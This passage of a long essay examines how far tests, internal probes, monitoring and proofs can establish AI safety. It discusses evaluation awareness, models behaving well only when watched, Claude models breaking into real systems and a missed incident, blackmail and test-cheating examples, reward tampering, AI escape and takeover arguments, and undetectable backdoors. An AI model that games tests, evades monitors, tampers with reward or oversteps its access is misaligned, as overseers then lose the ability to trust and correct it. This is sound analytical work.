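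If a model responds to differences between tests and real use, one remedy is to remove those differences. Designers usually start by asking people whether a test looks realistic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) built 904 scenarios to test how models behave under pressure, and had people rate 100 of them. The average rating was 4.10 out of 5. Plausibility scored lowest, at 3.86, partly because some scenarios deliberately imitate attacks that are rare in normal use.

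Such ratings help to exclude clumsy scenarios, but they measure how realistic the scenarios seem to people. A model may pick up a regularity across hundreds of scenarios that nobody rating five of them would notice. A more direct check would be to mix test transcripts with real ones and see how well models can sort them. Their accuracy would roughly indicate how recognizable the tests are.

A developer can also build tests from real conversations. The developer removes personal details from conversations with an older model, keeps the opening of each one, and has the new model write the next reply. The new model answers requests that people made in their own words, including some that no test designer would have thought of. This gives a better estimate of ordinary failures than invented scenarios do.

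The method assumes that next month's users will resemble last month's. That becomes less likely if the new model can do things the old one couldn't, because people will ask it to do them. An agent's work is also harder to replay than a conversation. If the invoice agent replies to a supplier, somebody has to simulate the supplier's answer. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistencies in simulated data or tool responses can reveal the test. Real inboxes also contain few forgeries, so a sample large enough to include the cleverest ones may be enormous.

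Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. At least for models already in use, OpenAI can therefore measure how closely tests resemble real use instead of assuming that they do. Applying that measurement to a new model still requires assuming that the gap will stay about the same, although it varied between the six models Hsu and Arnesen studied.

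### Reading and altering the model's internals

Researchers can also look inside the network for signs that it recognizes a test. They record its activations, the numbers that its nodes pass on, for inputs that look like tests and for inputs that don't. They then search for a direction v such that v · a, where a is the vector of activations, is usually higher for the inputs that look like tests. Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations should make the model treat a situation less like a test, and adding one should do the opposite. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a method of this kind for models with public weights.

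This can supply the size and direction of the effect, which Cheema found missing. Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Apparently, then, the test results made those models look safer than they were.

That conclusion depends on v representing "this is a test" and nothing else. If v also carries some of the model's general caution, subtracting it would make even a safe model behave worse, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the model had been behaving well only for the test. They can subtract unrelated directions of the same size to see whether any disturbance has the same effect. They can also subtract v while the model does work it already takes to be real. If its behaviour gets worse there too, subtracting v removes more than awareness of a test.

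#### Internal evidence of safety

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tester sees only behaviour, so evidence about the model's internal states offers a way around it. A tester who records those states can distinguish two hypotheses that predict identical actions, as long as they predict different states. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that today's tools are good enough to guarantee anything. Even after finding a difference, the tester has to know which pattern belongs to the safe model.

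In its investigation of Mythos 5, Anthropic used two tools to interpret the model's activations. One describes them in a paragraph of ordinary language, which sometimes includes fabricated details. The other scores how closely they resemble the activations that typically come before a given word. Anthropic gave weight to a finding when both tools pointed to the same concept. Together, they provided weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic's researchers still trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools.

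Those answers have a weakness too, because asking a model about a test can change what the question is meant to measure. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged this 13% of the time. The figure was 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

Evidence from inside a model can therefore justify suspicion more readily than confidence. If it shows that the model treated an audit as a test, that is a reason to discount the audit. Finding no such sign is evidence of safety only if the same method has detected test awareness in models known to have it, as with the alarm in the Bayesian example.

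### Watching models in use

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to watch how models behave in real use, which is what customers care about. This avoids having to assume that a test resembles real use.

Somebody has to recognise the harm in the records, which can take a long time. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts in which a model also had access. One of these contained an incident from January 2026 that staff discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

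Monitoring can also stop harm while it is happening. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. But the UK AI Security Institute has warned that monitoring is advancing too slowly compared with AI models themselves, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

A model may detect monitoring just as it detects a test. If it behaves well only while monitored, constant monitoring still protects users from the bad behaviour that monitoring prevents. The developer's safety claim then applies to the model and the monitoring together, and no longer holds if a customer runs the model without the monitoring.

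## Catastrophes that cannot be tested by letting them happen

Watching a model in real use works for harms that people can survive and learn from. If a model breaks into a company's database, the company can change its passwords and the developer can retrain the model. Nobody could correct the failure after an AI system had permanently escaped human control or killed everyone, so conclusive evidence that the system was unsafe would come too late.

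### The dilemma

In 2024 Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published an article in *Science* with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell about long-term planning agents, which nobody can test safely. These are programs designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. The invoice agent hardly qualifies because it deals with one bill at a time, but an agent given the job of maximising a company's profits over ten years would qualify.

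A tester who wants to know whether a very capable planning agent would escape human control could give it a real opportunity, but then it might escape. A fake opportunity is safer, but the agent might recognise it as fake and behave well so that people will release it. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024 that such tricks could work for years, and be described in hundreds of papers, before failing with the first agents that recognised them.

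The whole argument has five steps:

1. Some planning agents will become capable of escaping human control.
2. Nobody knows how to build such an agent so that it would decline the opportunity.
3. A test with a real opportunity could cause the disaster that the tester fears.
4. A capable agent may recognise a test without a real opportunity, so passing it proves little.
5. Therefore nobody should build these agents until there is another way to show that they are safe.

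Cohen argues that reinforcement learning could give an agent a reason to take the opportunity. In this kind of training, a program receives a number called a reward and learns to act in ways that raise it. Suppose an agent receives a point for each bill it handles correctly. It could earn points by handling bills or by taking over the computer that awards the points. In an earlier paper, Cohen and two colleagues assumed an agent that forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, gathers information whenever that is worthwhile, does not rule out in advance that it would gain by tampering with its reward, and can try tampering with little to lose. They argue that such an agent would probably take over if it could. It would then use its resources to stop anyone from interrupting the reward, and because the risk of interruption never falls to zero, it would always have a use for more resources.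 *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which Cohen wrote with Marcus Hutter for The Conversation, concludes that humanity would probably not survive the release of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

This argument is conditional, and Cohen does not apply it to every capable AI. He exempts programs that imitate people, since better imitation only makes them more like people. He has also proposed an agent that talks to one person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it gets before the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing anything outside. In 2024 he said that chatbots' strength came mostly from imitating human text and that their reinforcement learning was still weak. The unresolved dispute about scheming includes whether heavier reinforcement learning produces an agent that pursues reward for its own sake or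 one with a collection of useful habits.

Cohen and his four co-authors propose a severe policy. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's institute at Berkeley, quotes them as saying that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents) and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Since nobody can test directly which agents would escape, Cohen suggests that regulators go by a list of dangerous capabilities and the amount of computation used in training. He admits that computation is a crude measure and that the rules would stop some harmless agents. He would relax them as the science improved, but he does not think governments can wait for a precise boundary.

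The dilemma leaves out the many real but limited opportunities between a harmless imitation and a chance to take over the world. For example, a tester can give an agent access to a real account with $500 in it. If the agent steals the money, the tester has refuted the claim that it is safe, at a cost of $500. If it doesn't, it may be honest or it may be waiting for a bigger account. Small tests can therefore expose an impatient or careless agent, but Cohen is right that they can't show that a patient one is safe.

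Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents of 2026 showed both sides of the dilemma on a small scale. Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that accidentally gave them the opportunity. The simulation Anthropic built afterwards was safe, but it couldn't show what newer models would do to a real company.

### Karnofsky's four problems

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars. Engineers crash test cars and drive them on quiet roads, and the results are a good guide to how the cars will behave in traffic. If the engineers miss something, the usual result is a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons, each named after an analogy, why an AI system that looks safe in tests may offer less assurance than such a car.

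The Lance Armstrong problem is named after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. Suppose a developer changes how it trains a model and then catches the model deceiving people less often. The model may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when it would get caught. The developer can't tell which from the number of deceptions it detects. Other evidence can sometimes settle the question, just as an investigation exposed Armstrong more than five years after his last win.

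An AI system may behave well while people can still shut it down, but that is little evidence of what it would do if they couldn't. Shakespeare's King Lear gives up his throne to the two daughters who flatter him, and they show their contempt once he has no power over them. Regulators could catch Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by driving its cars on ordinary roads, but, as Karnofsky points out, nobody should put an AI system in a position to disempower humanity just to see what it does. The resulting lack of evidence doesn't establish that the system would change its behaviour. The play doesn't support that prediction as a general rule either, since Lear's third daughter refuses to flatter him and stays loyal.

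The lab mice problem was that researchers had hardly any models capable of deceiving their supervisors, so studying deception was like studying human medicine using only mice. This description is now out of date, since researchers have caught several models scheming or cheating in tests. Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary. His remaining worry is that once suitable models exist, companies will be moving too fast to learn much from them.

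Karnofsky compares preparing for AI systems far more capable than people to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Such systems might collude so well that nobody could use one to supervise another, or rearrange their own internals to mislead anyone who inspects them. Karnofsky does not think high confidence is justified either way about whether such systems will exist. If they do, success with weaker systems would not guarantee success with them.

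He ends with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child devises. Honest candidates, flatterers and thieves may all do well. But developers have some advantages over the child. They can repeat an interview a thousand times with a candidate who remembers none of the earlier interviews, change one detail each time, and look for signs of dishonesty in the candidate's head.

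### The charge that predictions of doom fit anything

The best-known prediction of catastrophe comes from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that training gives AI systems strange goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence (a system that outperforms humans at almost every mental task) would therefore kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing such goals.

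In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of practising something closer to theology than science. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions about weaker systems, not for a murderous superintelligence, and argue that a theory which makes predictions only about superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

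Taken literally, the book's title is falsifiable. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and people survived, though the claim would need a deadline, because the superintelligence might kill them later. It can't be tested in practice, because the only decisive test is to build a superintelligence, and if the claim is true, no human would survive to verify it. The complaint of Barnett and colleagues is therefore about the theory behind the title, and whether anything observable today could count against it.

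Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviour by current models that they say is just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Their examples include Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, and therefore fits a theory of "human drives" better. But people have done almost everything that a language model could describe or attempt, so the theory of human drives rules out very little. It too can be criticised as untestable unless its supporters say which behaviour would refute it.

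Barnett and colleagues have a stronger argument when they discuss good behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone has caught a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendliness is weak evidence about a model's goals, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That could be true, but they argue that nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

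Bayes' rule supports part of this complaint. Suppose a test would catch a model blackmailing someone with probability 50% if models have dangerous goals, and 10% if they don't. Blackmail then multiplies the odds of dangerous goals by five, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or a little over half. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that good behaviour is much weaker evidence than bad behaviour, but if they count blackmail as evidence for their theory, they must count its absence as some evidence against it.

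#### Dangers without early signs

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no known model can take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. Everyone should then expect good behaviour, whatever the model's goals. This reply works for a model that can judge its chances accurately. But if training often produced dangerous goals, some models would probably misjudge their chances and try too early. The absence of such attempts is therefore some evidence against the theory, and this evidence becomes stronger as models become more capable.

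Barnett and colleagues expect developers to catch problems in time. They point out that Microsoft is neither a simple tool that people can switch off nor powerful enough to take over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe failures and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers get only one try, because they can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that their book does not make clear why there should be a clean break between those systems and ones that could kill everyone. Even a gradual transition does not guarantee safety, because a safety method can gradually stop working without anyone noticing.

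#### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. This is sometimes true. A person playing chess against the program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

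In both examples, people are confident about the outcome because they have tested the underlying theory many times. Stockfish has beaten many opponents and physicists have measured many decays, but nobody has observed a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity. A correct theory of the outcome also usually predicts some of what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in ten years can say where telescopes will see it next month. So the reply shows that a prediction of doom could be sound without a detailed forecast of the path, but it gives no reason to think that this particular prediction is sound.

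#### Predictions already made

Some defenders say that Yudkowsky's side has already made successful predictions, such as that AI systems would find unintended ways to earn their rewards. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes this example. Researchers had reported the behaviour long before, so predicting it earns a theory little credit. In a 1998 paper on a simulated bicycle, for instance, researchers rewarded the program for riding towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

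Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This was a risky prediction in Popper's sense, and humanity's survival past 2010 refuted it. That failure is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, though, as Shariatmadari says, a serial doom-monger can still be right.

### What the incidents of 2026 settled

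Before Claude models broke into real systems, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing AI, such as flattery and cheating to earn rewards. By that standard, unauthorised attacks on outside organisations are now among the most plausible risks too. The incidents also weaken any argument that serious misconduct happens only in scenarios researchers design to provoke it.

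The models were recklessly pursuing a task that people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign that they were hiding a goal of their own or trying to gain power over anyone. Their behavior therefore does not confirm the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares. An AI system that recklessly pursues its task could still cause a disaster, but not the one described in their book.

The record is mixed on whether developers can correct failures as they go. Anthropic found the intrusions, published them and built monitors that caught the same behaviour in tests. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer through this kind of correction. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, and one incident went unnoticed for seven months. That delay was tolerable because the harm was limited, but finding out months later would not help if a system could do irreversible damage within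 a week.

### What "it has not happened yet" is worth

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, put it at 0.12%.

Suppose an observer thinks each group is equally likely to have the right figure, and spreads each risk evenly over 77 years. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 97.4% if the concerned group is right and 99.98% if the sceptical group is right. After such a decade, the observer's confidence in the concerned group falls from 50% to 49.3%. If the danger begins only when systems reach a certain level of capability, years without a catastrophe before then are even weaker evidence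 against the concerned group.

The same clean decade would count much more heavily against a more drastic forecast. If one side had predicted a 99.5% chance of extinction within ten years and the other almost none, the observer's confidence in the first side would fall from 50% to about 0.5%. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence against a confident prediction with a near deadline, but it is hardly any evidence against a moderate risk spread over a century. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and even a clean century would not settle it.

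A clean record hardly counts against a 20% risk, but pessimists can't cite it as support for that estimate either. They have to base the estimate on other evidence, such as how training shapes goals and how quickly systems gain dangerous abilities.

### Who has to prove what

Cohen and his colleagues want developers of the most capable planning agents to prove safety first. Barnett and colleagues think that anyone who predicts that everyone will die should provide some evidence. No decisive test can show in advance that such an agent is safe or that it is dangerous, so each rule almost automatically favours the side that doesn't have to prove its case.

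The choice between the rules depends on how much harm each mistake would do. S.K. argues that nobody should build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide, even if the other 80% leads to utopia. Kraus thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. But delay also does harm, including the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved. Suppose that a delay would halve the risk but do 1% as much harm as extinction. The delay is well worth it on the concerned group's estimate, where it removes ten percentage points of risk, but not on the sceptics' estimate, where it removes only 0.06 points. Calling the possible loss infinite doesn't avoid this calculation, because any danger, however far-fetched, would then justify banning almost anything.

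A fairer arrangement would divide the burden of proof. Whoever wants to stop a system should first show that it, or one like it, has the abilities a catastrophe would require, such as breaking into well-defended networks or copying itself to other computers. Testers can check many of these abilities separately in isolated environments, although a model might deliberately underperform. If they find such abilities, the developer should then have to show why the system won't use them to cause a catastrophe. Cohen's list of dangerous capabilities already works somewhat like this. But the developer's burden may be impossible to meet, which would make a temporary ban permanent. Herley's ratchet would then apply to whole classes of AI. To avoid that, a government would have to state at the start of a ban what evidence would end it.

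### Observations that both sides could accept in advance

Bets normally show how seriously people take their forecasts, but nobody can collect winnings after extinction. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a pessimist therefore suggested that a sceptic pay the pessimist $1,000 upfront and get $2,000 back in 2035, adjusted for interest, if the world still existed. Allowing for investment returns of 7.5% a year and a 25% chance of never being repaid, the sceptic calculated that the repayment would have to be at least 2.56 times the stake in real terms. The odds in such a bet therefore depend as much on whether two strangers trust each other as on the danger of AI.

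Questions that will be answered sooner are more useful. Rosenberg and colleagues had their two groups work together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees* describes a related method that draws such questions from structured interviews with experts. Eight forecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their view of the risk of extinction. On average, the questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

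The dispute between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares suggests some measurements of this kind:

| Measurement over the next three generations of models | Result that should worry optimists | Result that should reassure pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders count unauthorised actions per million real tasks | The rate rises despite repeated fixes | The rate keeps falling as models get more freedom to act |
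| Developers apply a safety method from one generation to the next without changing it | The method suddenly stops working | The method keeps most of its effect |
| One team trains hidden goals into models and another tries to find them | The searchers do worse as models become more capable | The searchers keep finding the goals |

The falling rate in the top row would not reassure anyone who thinks models have merely learned to hide their misconduct, so it should be considered together with the search for hidden goals. Someone who expects a sudden jump in capability could see good results on all three measurements and still predict disaster. That person should say beforehand how much good results would lower their forecast. If good results would not lower it at all, Barnett and colleagues are right about that version of the prediction.

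## Whether proof can take the place of testing

A proof of safety would not require running the system, so it would avoid Cohen's dilemma, in which a test is either dangerous or easy to recognise as a test. It could also cover every possible input, including those no tester would think of, as Intel's proofs do for division. But several authors argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe, and some rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

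### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem applies to any question about what a program does, however its code is written, if the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. An example is "Will this program ever pay a forged bill?" According to the theorem, no method a computer could follow will answer such a question correctly for every program.

Suppose a checker could read any program and always report correctly whether it will ever pay a forged bill. A programmer could then write an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own code. The agent pays the next forged bill if the checker reports "safe" but shuts down and never pays anything if the report is "unsafe". Either report is wrong, so no checker can be right about every program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* uses this argument to show that no program can check the alignment of every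 AI model, even if people had already agreed exactly which outputs are acceptable.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, reach a similar conclusion from Alan Turing's proof that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They imagine a program that runs a second program and harms people once the second one stops. Anyone who could always tell whether the first program does harm could also tell whether the second one stops, which Turing proved impossible. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as input.

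Such results don't mean that no particular AI system can be proved safe, though people often infer this. A three-line program that adds up bills and has no connection to a bank will never pay a forged one, and proving this is easy. As an illustration, Alfonseca and colleagues describe tiny abstract computers with five internal states. One of these computers stops only after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. No method can determine for machines of every size whether they ever stop. In 2024, however, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined this for all of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, with a proof that a computer checked.

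A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know". For example, a regulator could require developers to supply a proof of safety and reject every system that comes without one. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. The regulator would reject some safe systems because nobody had proved them safe, but it would never accept an unsafe one as long as the proof's assumptions were true.

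In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the simplest design that allows such a proof is a filter that replaces any unacceptable output of a neural network with a harmless default. The invoice agent could have a filter like this, which lets a payment through only if the account is on an approved list. Proving that the filter works requires no knowledge of the network's weights. The designer also has to limit how long the system can run, because a network that never finishes produces no output for the filter to check.

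Alfonseca and colleagues don't think this helps with a superintelligence. They accept that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a system meant to solve problems like epidemics and poverty can't be restricted in that way. One reason is that programmers would write it in a language that can express any program. But people prove things about particular programs in such languages, so this is not much of an obstacle. Their other reason, that the system's input is the state of the world, is more serious. For example, whether a payment does harm depends on what happens after the money is sent, and a gate can check only what somebody has defined.

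### The premises behind a proof of impossibility

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much broader claim that there are five separate mathematical barriers to AI that is both safe and highly capable. Most of the argument assumes that a system is safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input, and that the system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs.

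Yao argues from these premises that checking safety is coNP-complete. This makes it as hard, in the worst case, as confirming that a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. But the worst case is set by the hardest systems, while a developer needs a proof for only one system and can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

Yao says the result also holds for systems that may fail occasionally. But the theorem requires the permitted failure rate to be smaller than the system's lowest possible nonzero failure rate, so it still permits no failures. It doesn't cover a claim such as "fewer than one failure in 10,000 inboxes", which a tester can gather evidence for by sampling.

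Another supposed barrier is that safe systems are too rare for training to find. One version of this argument depends on exactly one possible behaviour being safe, but an agent can handle invoices in countless ways without paying a forgery. In another version, safe networks occupy zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, because a tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe. But a tiny change can do this only to networks on the edge of being unsafe. If a network's outputs are well within safe limits, networks with slightly different weights are safe too, and together they occupy some volume. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 random policies, 0.372% had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%.

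Yao also describes a paradox in which developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, yet would need examples covering all those rules to make the result safe. Yao overlooks that the rules for safety can be much shorter than the rules for the task. For example, a developer who can't write down how to read every invoice can still write the rule "pay only accounts on this list".

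The insistence on worst cases is easier to defend. Yao argues that a capable system with the wrong goal will look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average performance doesn't offer much reassurance. This is a good reason to want proofs about such systems, but it doesn't show that proofs are impossible. Yao writes in the same paper that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility", and lists developing systems with safety built into their structure as one option.

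### Flaws that a buyer cannot find

A buyer usually can't choose the structure, because someone else has already trained the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets anyone with a secret key get the answer they want by slightly changing an application, for example the last digits of the amount. The bank could test the model on thousands of ordinary applications and find it as accurate as the company promised.

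Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the model from one that honest training produced. "Efficient" means that the running time doesn't explode as the model grows. They prove that such backdoors exist for three combinations of models and buyers, each under an unproved assumption from cryptography or a related field:

| What the buyer can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
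|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories | At least one digital signature scheme is secure |
| Everything, including weights and training data | Models using a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| Everything, including weights and training data | Simple random networks with one hidden layer | It is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph (the planted clique problem) |

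The results that assume the buyer can examine everything cover models far simpler than today's language models. They do not show that any company has planted such a flaw, or that every flaw is undetectable.

They do limit what certification can achieve. If no efficient procedure can tell honest models from backdoored ones, any efficient check that passes most of the honest models must also pass most of the backdoored ones. An inspector who sees only the finished model therefore can't solve the problem by being more thorough. The bank has to trust the company, supervise the training, or ask for evidence of how it was done.

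#### The assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

AI has recently overturned some long-held beliefs about which problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Goldwasser and colleagues did not assume the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow also notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

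The news about signatures is more relevant. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and include signature schemes. A researcher at Anthropic, working with an AI model, had also developed an attack on HAWK, another signature scheme. But the backdoor result assumes only that at least one secure signature scheme exists, so breaking others doesn't refute that assumption.

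Anthropic found a quantum attack that exploits extra algebraic structure in some lattices, but the lattice problems behind the backdoor result don't have that structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for these systems. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the research does not weaken these systems. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the review group's assessment does not depend on Goldwasser's opinion.

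*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no efficient method for finding planted cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the graph.

All three assumptions therefore still stood in early December 2026, though a single fast algorithm could refute any of them.

#### Removing a flaw without finding it

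A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways. The company could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure, as long as the random numbers came from a source the buyer trusts. This takes the company much more work than training alone, and it doesn't help a buyer who relies on the company to choose the procedure. The buyer could train the model a little further, but some backdoors survive that. Adding random noise to each input can also work, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs.

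Goldwasser and other colleagues developed the idea further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, published in 2025. Their methods use what the buyer knows about the correct answers. In the simplest case, the correct answer f is a linear function, so

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of asking the model about x, the buyer picks r at random, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts. Neither question is likely to be one of the rare inputs that trigger the backdoor, even if x is. The buyer gets the right answer without ever learning whether the model had a backdoor. This works only if the right answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, and there is no such pattern for the right reply to an email.

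The danger also depends on what the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. A defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule that triggers such a backdoor by repeating the attacker's training, given as many labelled examples of triggering and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. The proof doesn't show how to obtain those examples, which may be difficult. But it does mean that cryptography can protect a backdoor only if the attacker has more control over the training or the weights, as the company that trains the model does.

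### Guaranteed safe AI

If a finished model is too hard to inspect, developers could instead build systems that come with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a programme for doing this. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a specification, which states exactly which effects are acceptable;
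- a verifier, which produces a proof, one that others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

For the invoice agent, the world model would cover what the bank does with a payment order and who can edit the list of suppliers. The specification might be that no money goes to anyone who hasn't delivered what the customer ordered. The proof could show that the agent meets this specification, or that it fails with at most a stated probability. Either guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the model describes.

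The main objection is that nobody has an agreed specification of harm in the open world. If the agent holds back a genuine payment because the bank details look suspicious, and a small supplier goes bankrupt as a result, people will disagree about whether the agent did harm. Yao points out that if a system must avoid everything that any affected person considers unsafe, each additional person can only make the list longer, until it may forbid every action. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* assumes that somebody has already written the specification, but acknowledges that writing it is the main difficulty in practice.

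Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't have to include everything people care about. A hospital can require that a drug pump never exceed a certain dose per hour without defining harm. A specification can also be stricter than necessary, for instance by forbidding all internet connections because some would be dangerous. These replies work where harm can only occur through a narrow channel that the designers control, such as a valve or a bank transfer. They work badly for a chatbot that gives advice. The same sentence about toxic doses helps a nurse and a poisoner, so a rule about the text alone will either block the nurse or help the poisoner. To tell them apart, the world model would have to predict what each reader will do.

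Supporters can also say that testing has the same problem, since a scoring rule is a specification too. That is true, but a tester who sees an unexpected kind of harm can change the scoring rule and run the test again. A proof covers only the harms defined beforehand and does not reveal any that were left out.

### seL4 and Spectre

The world model can be wrong even for an ordinary computer. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code did exactly what the specification described. The project took about 20 person-years, including the work on methods and tools. By 2013 the researchers had also proved that seL4, when configured correctly, stops programs from passing information to each other without permission.

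That proof describes a processor that carries out one instruction after another. To save time, real processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in its fast temporary memory. In January 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw called Spectre, which affected most modern processors. A hostile program could exploit it to work out another program's secrets from those traces by measuring how long certain operations took.

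Spectre did not reveal a mistake in the seL4 proof. The researchers had stated that their proof assumed the hardware worked correctly and did not cover leaks through timing. But a customer who knew only that mathematicians had proved seL4 secure might have concluded that no program running on it could steal another's data, and on many chips that was false.

People discovered Spectre by experimenting on real processors. Proof therefore moves some of the testing from the program to the assumptions. This can save a lot of work, because thousands of programs can rely on the same description of a processor. But no number of experiments can verify that a processor has no other way of leaking information. Assumptions about attackers are also a weak point, as Herley argued about passwords. A world model for an AI system that deals with the public would also have to describe people, whom nobody designed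 and who may act differently once they know about the proof.

### When AI writes the proofs

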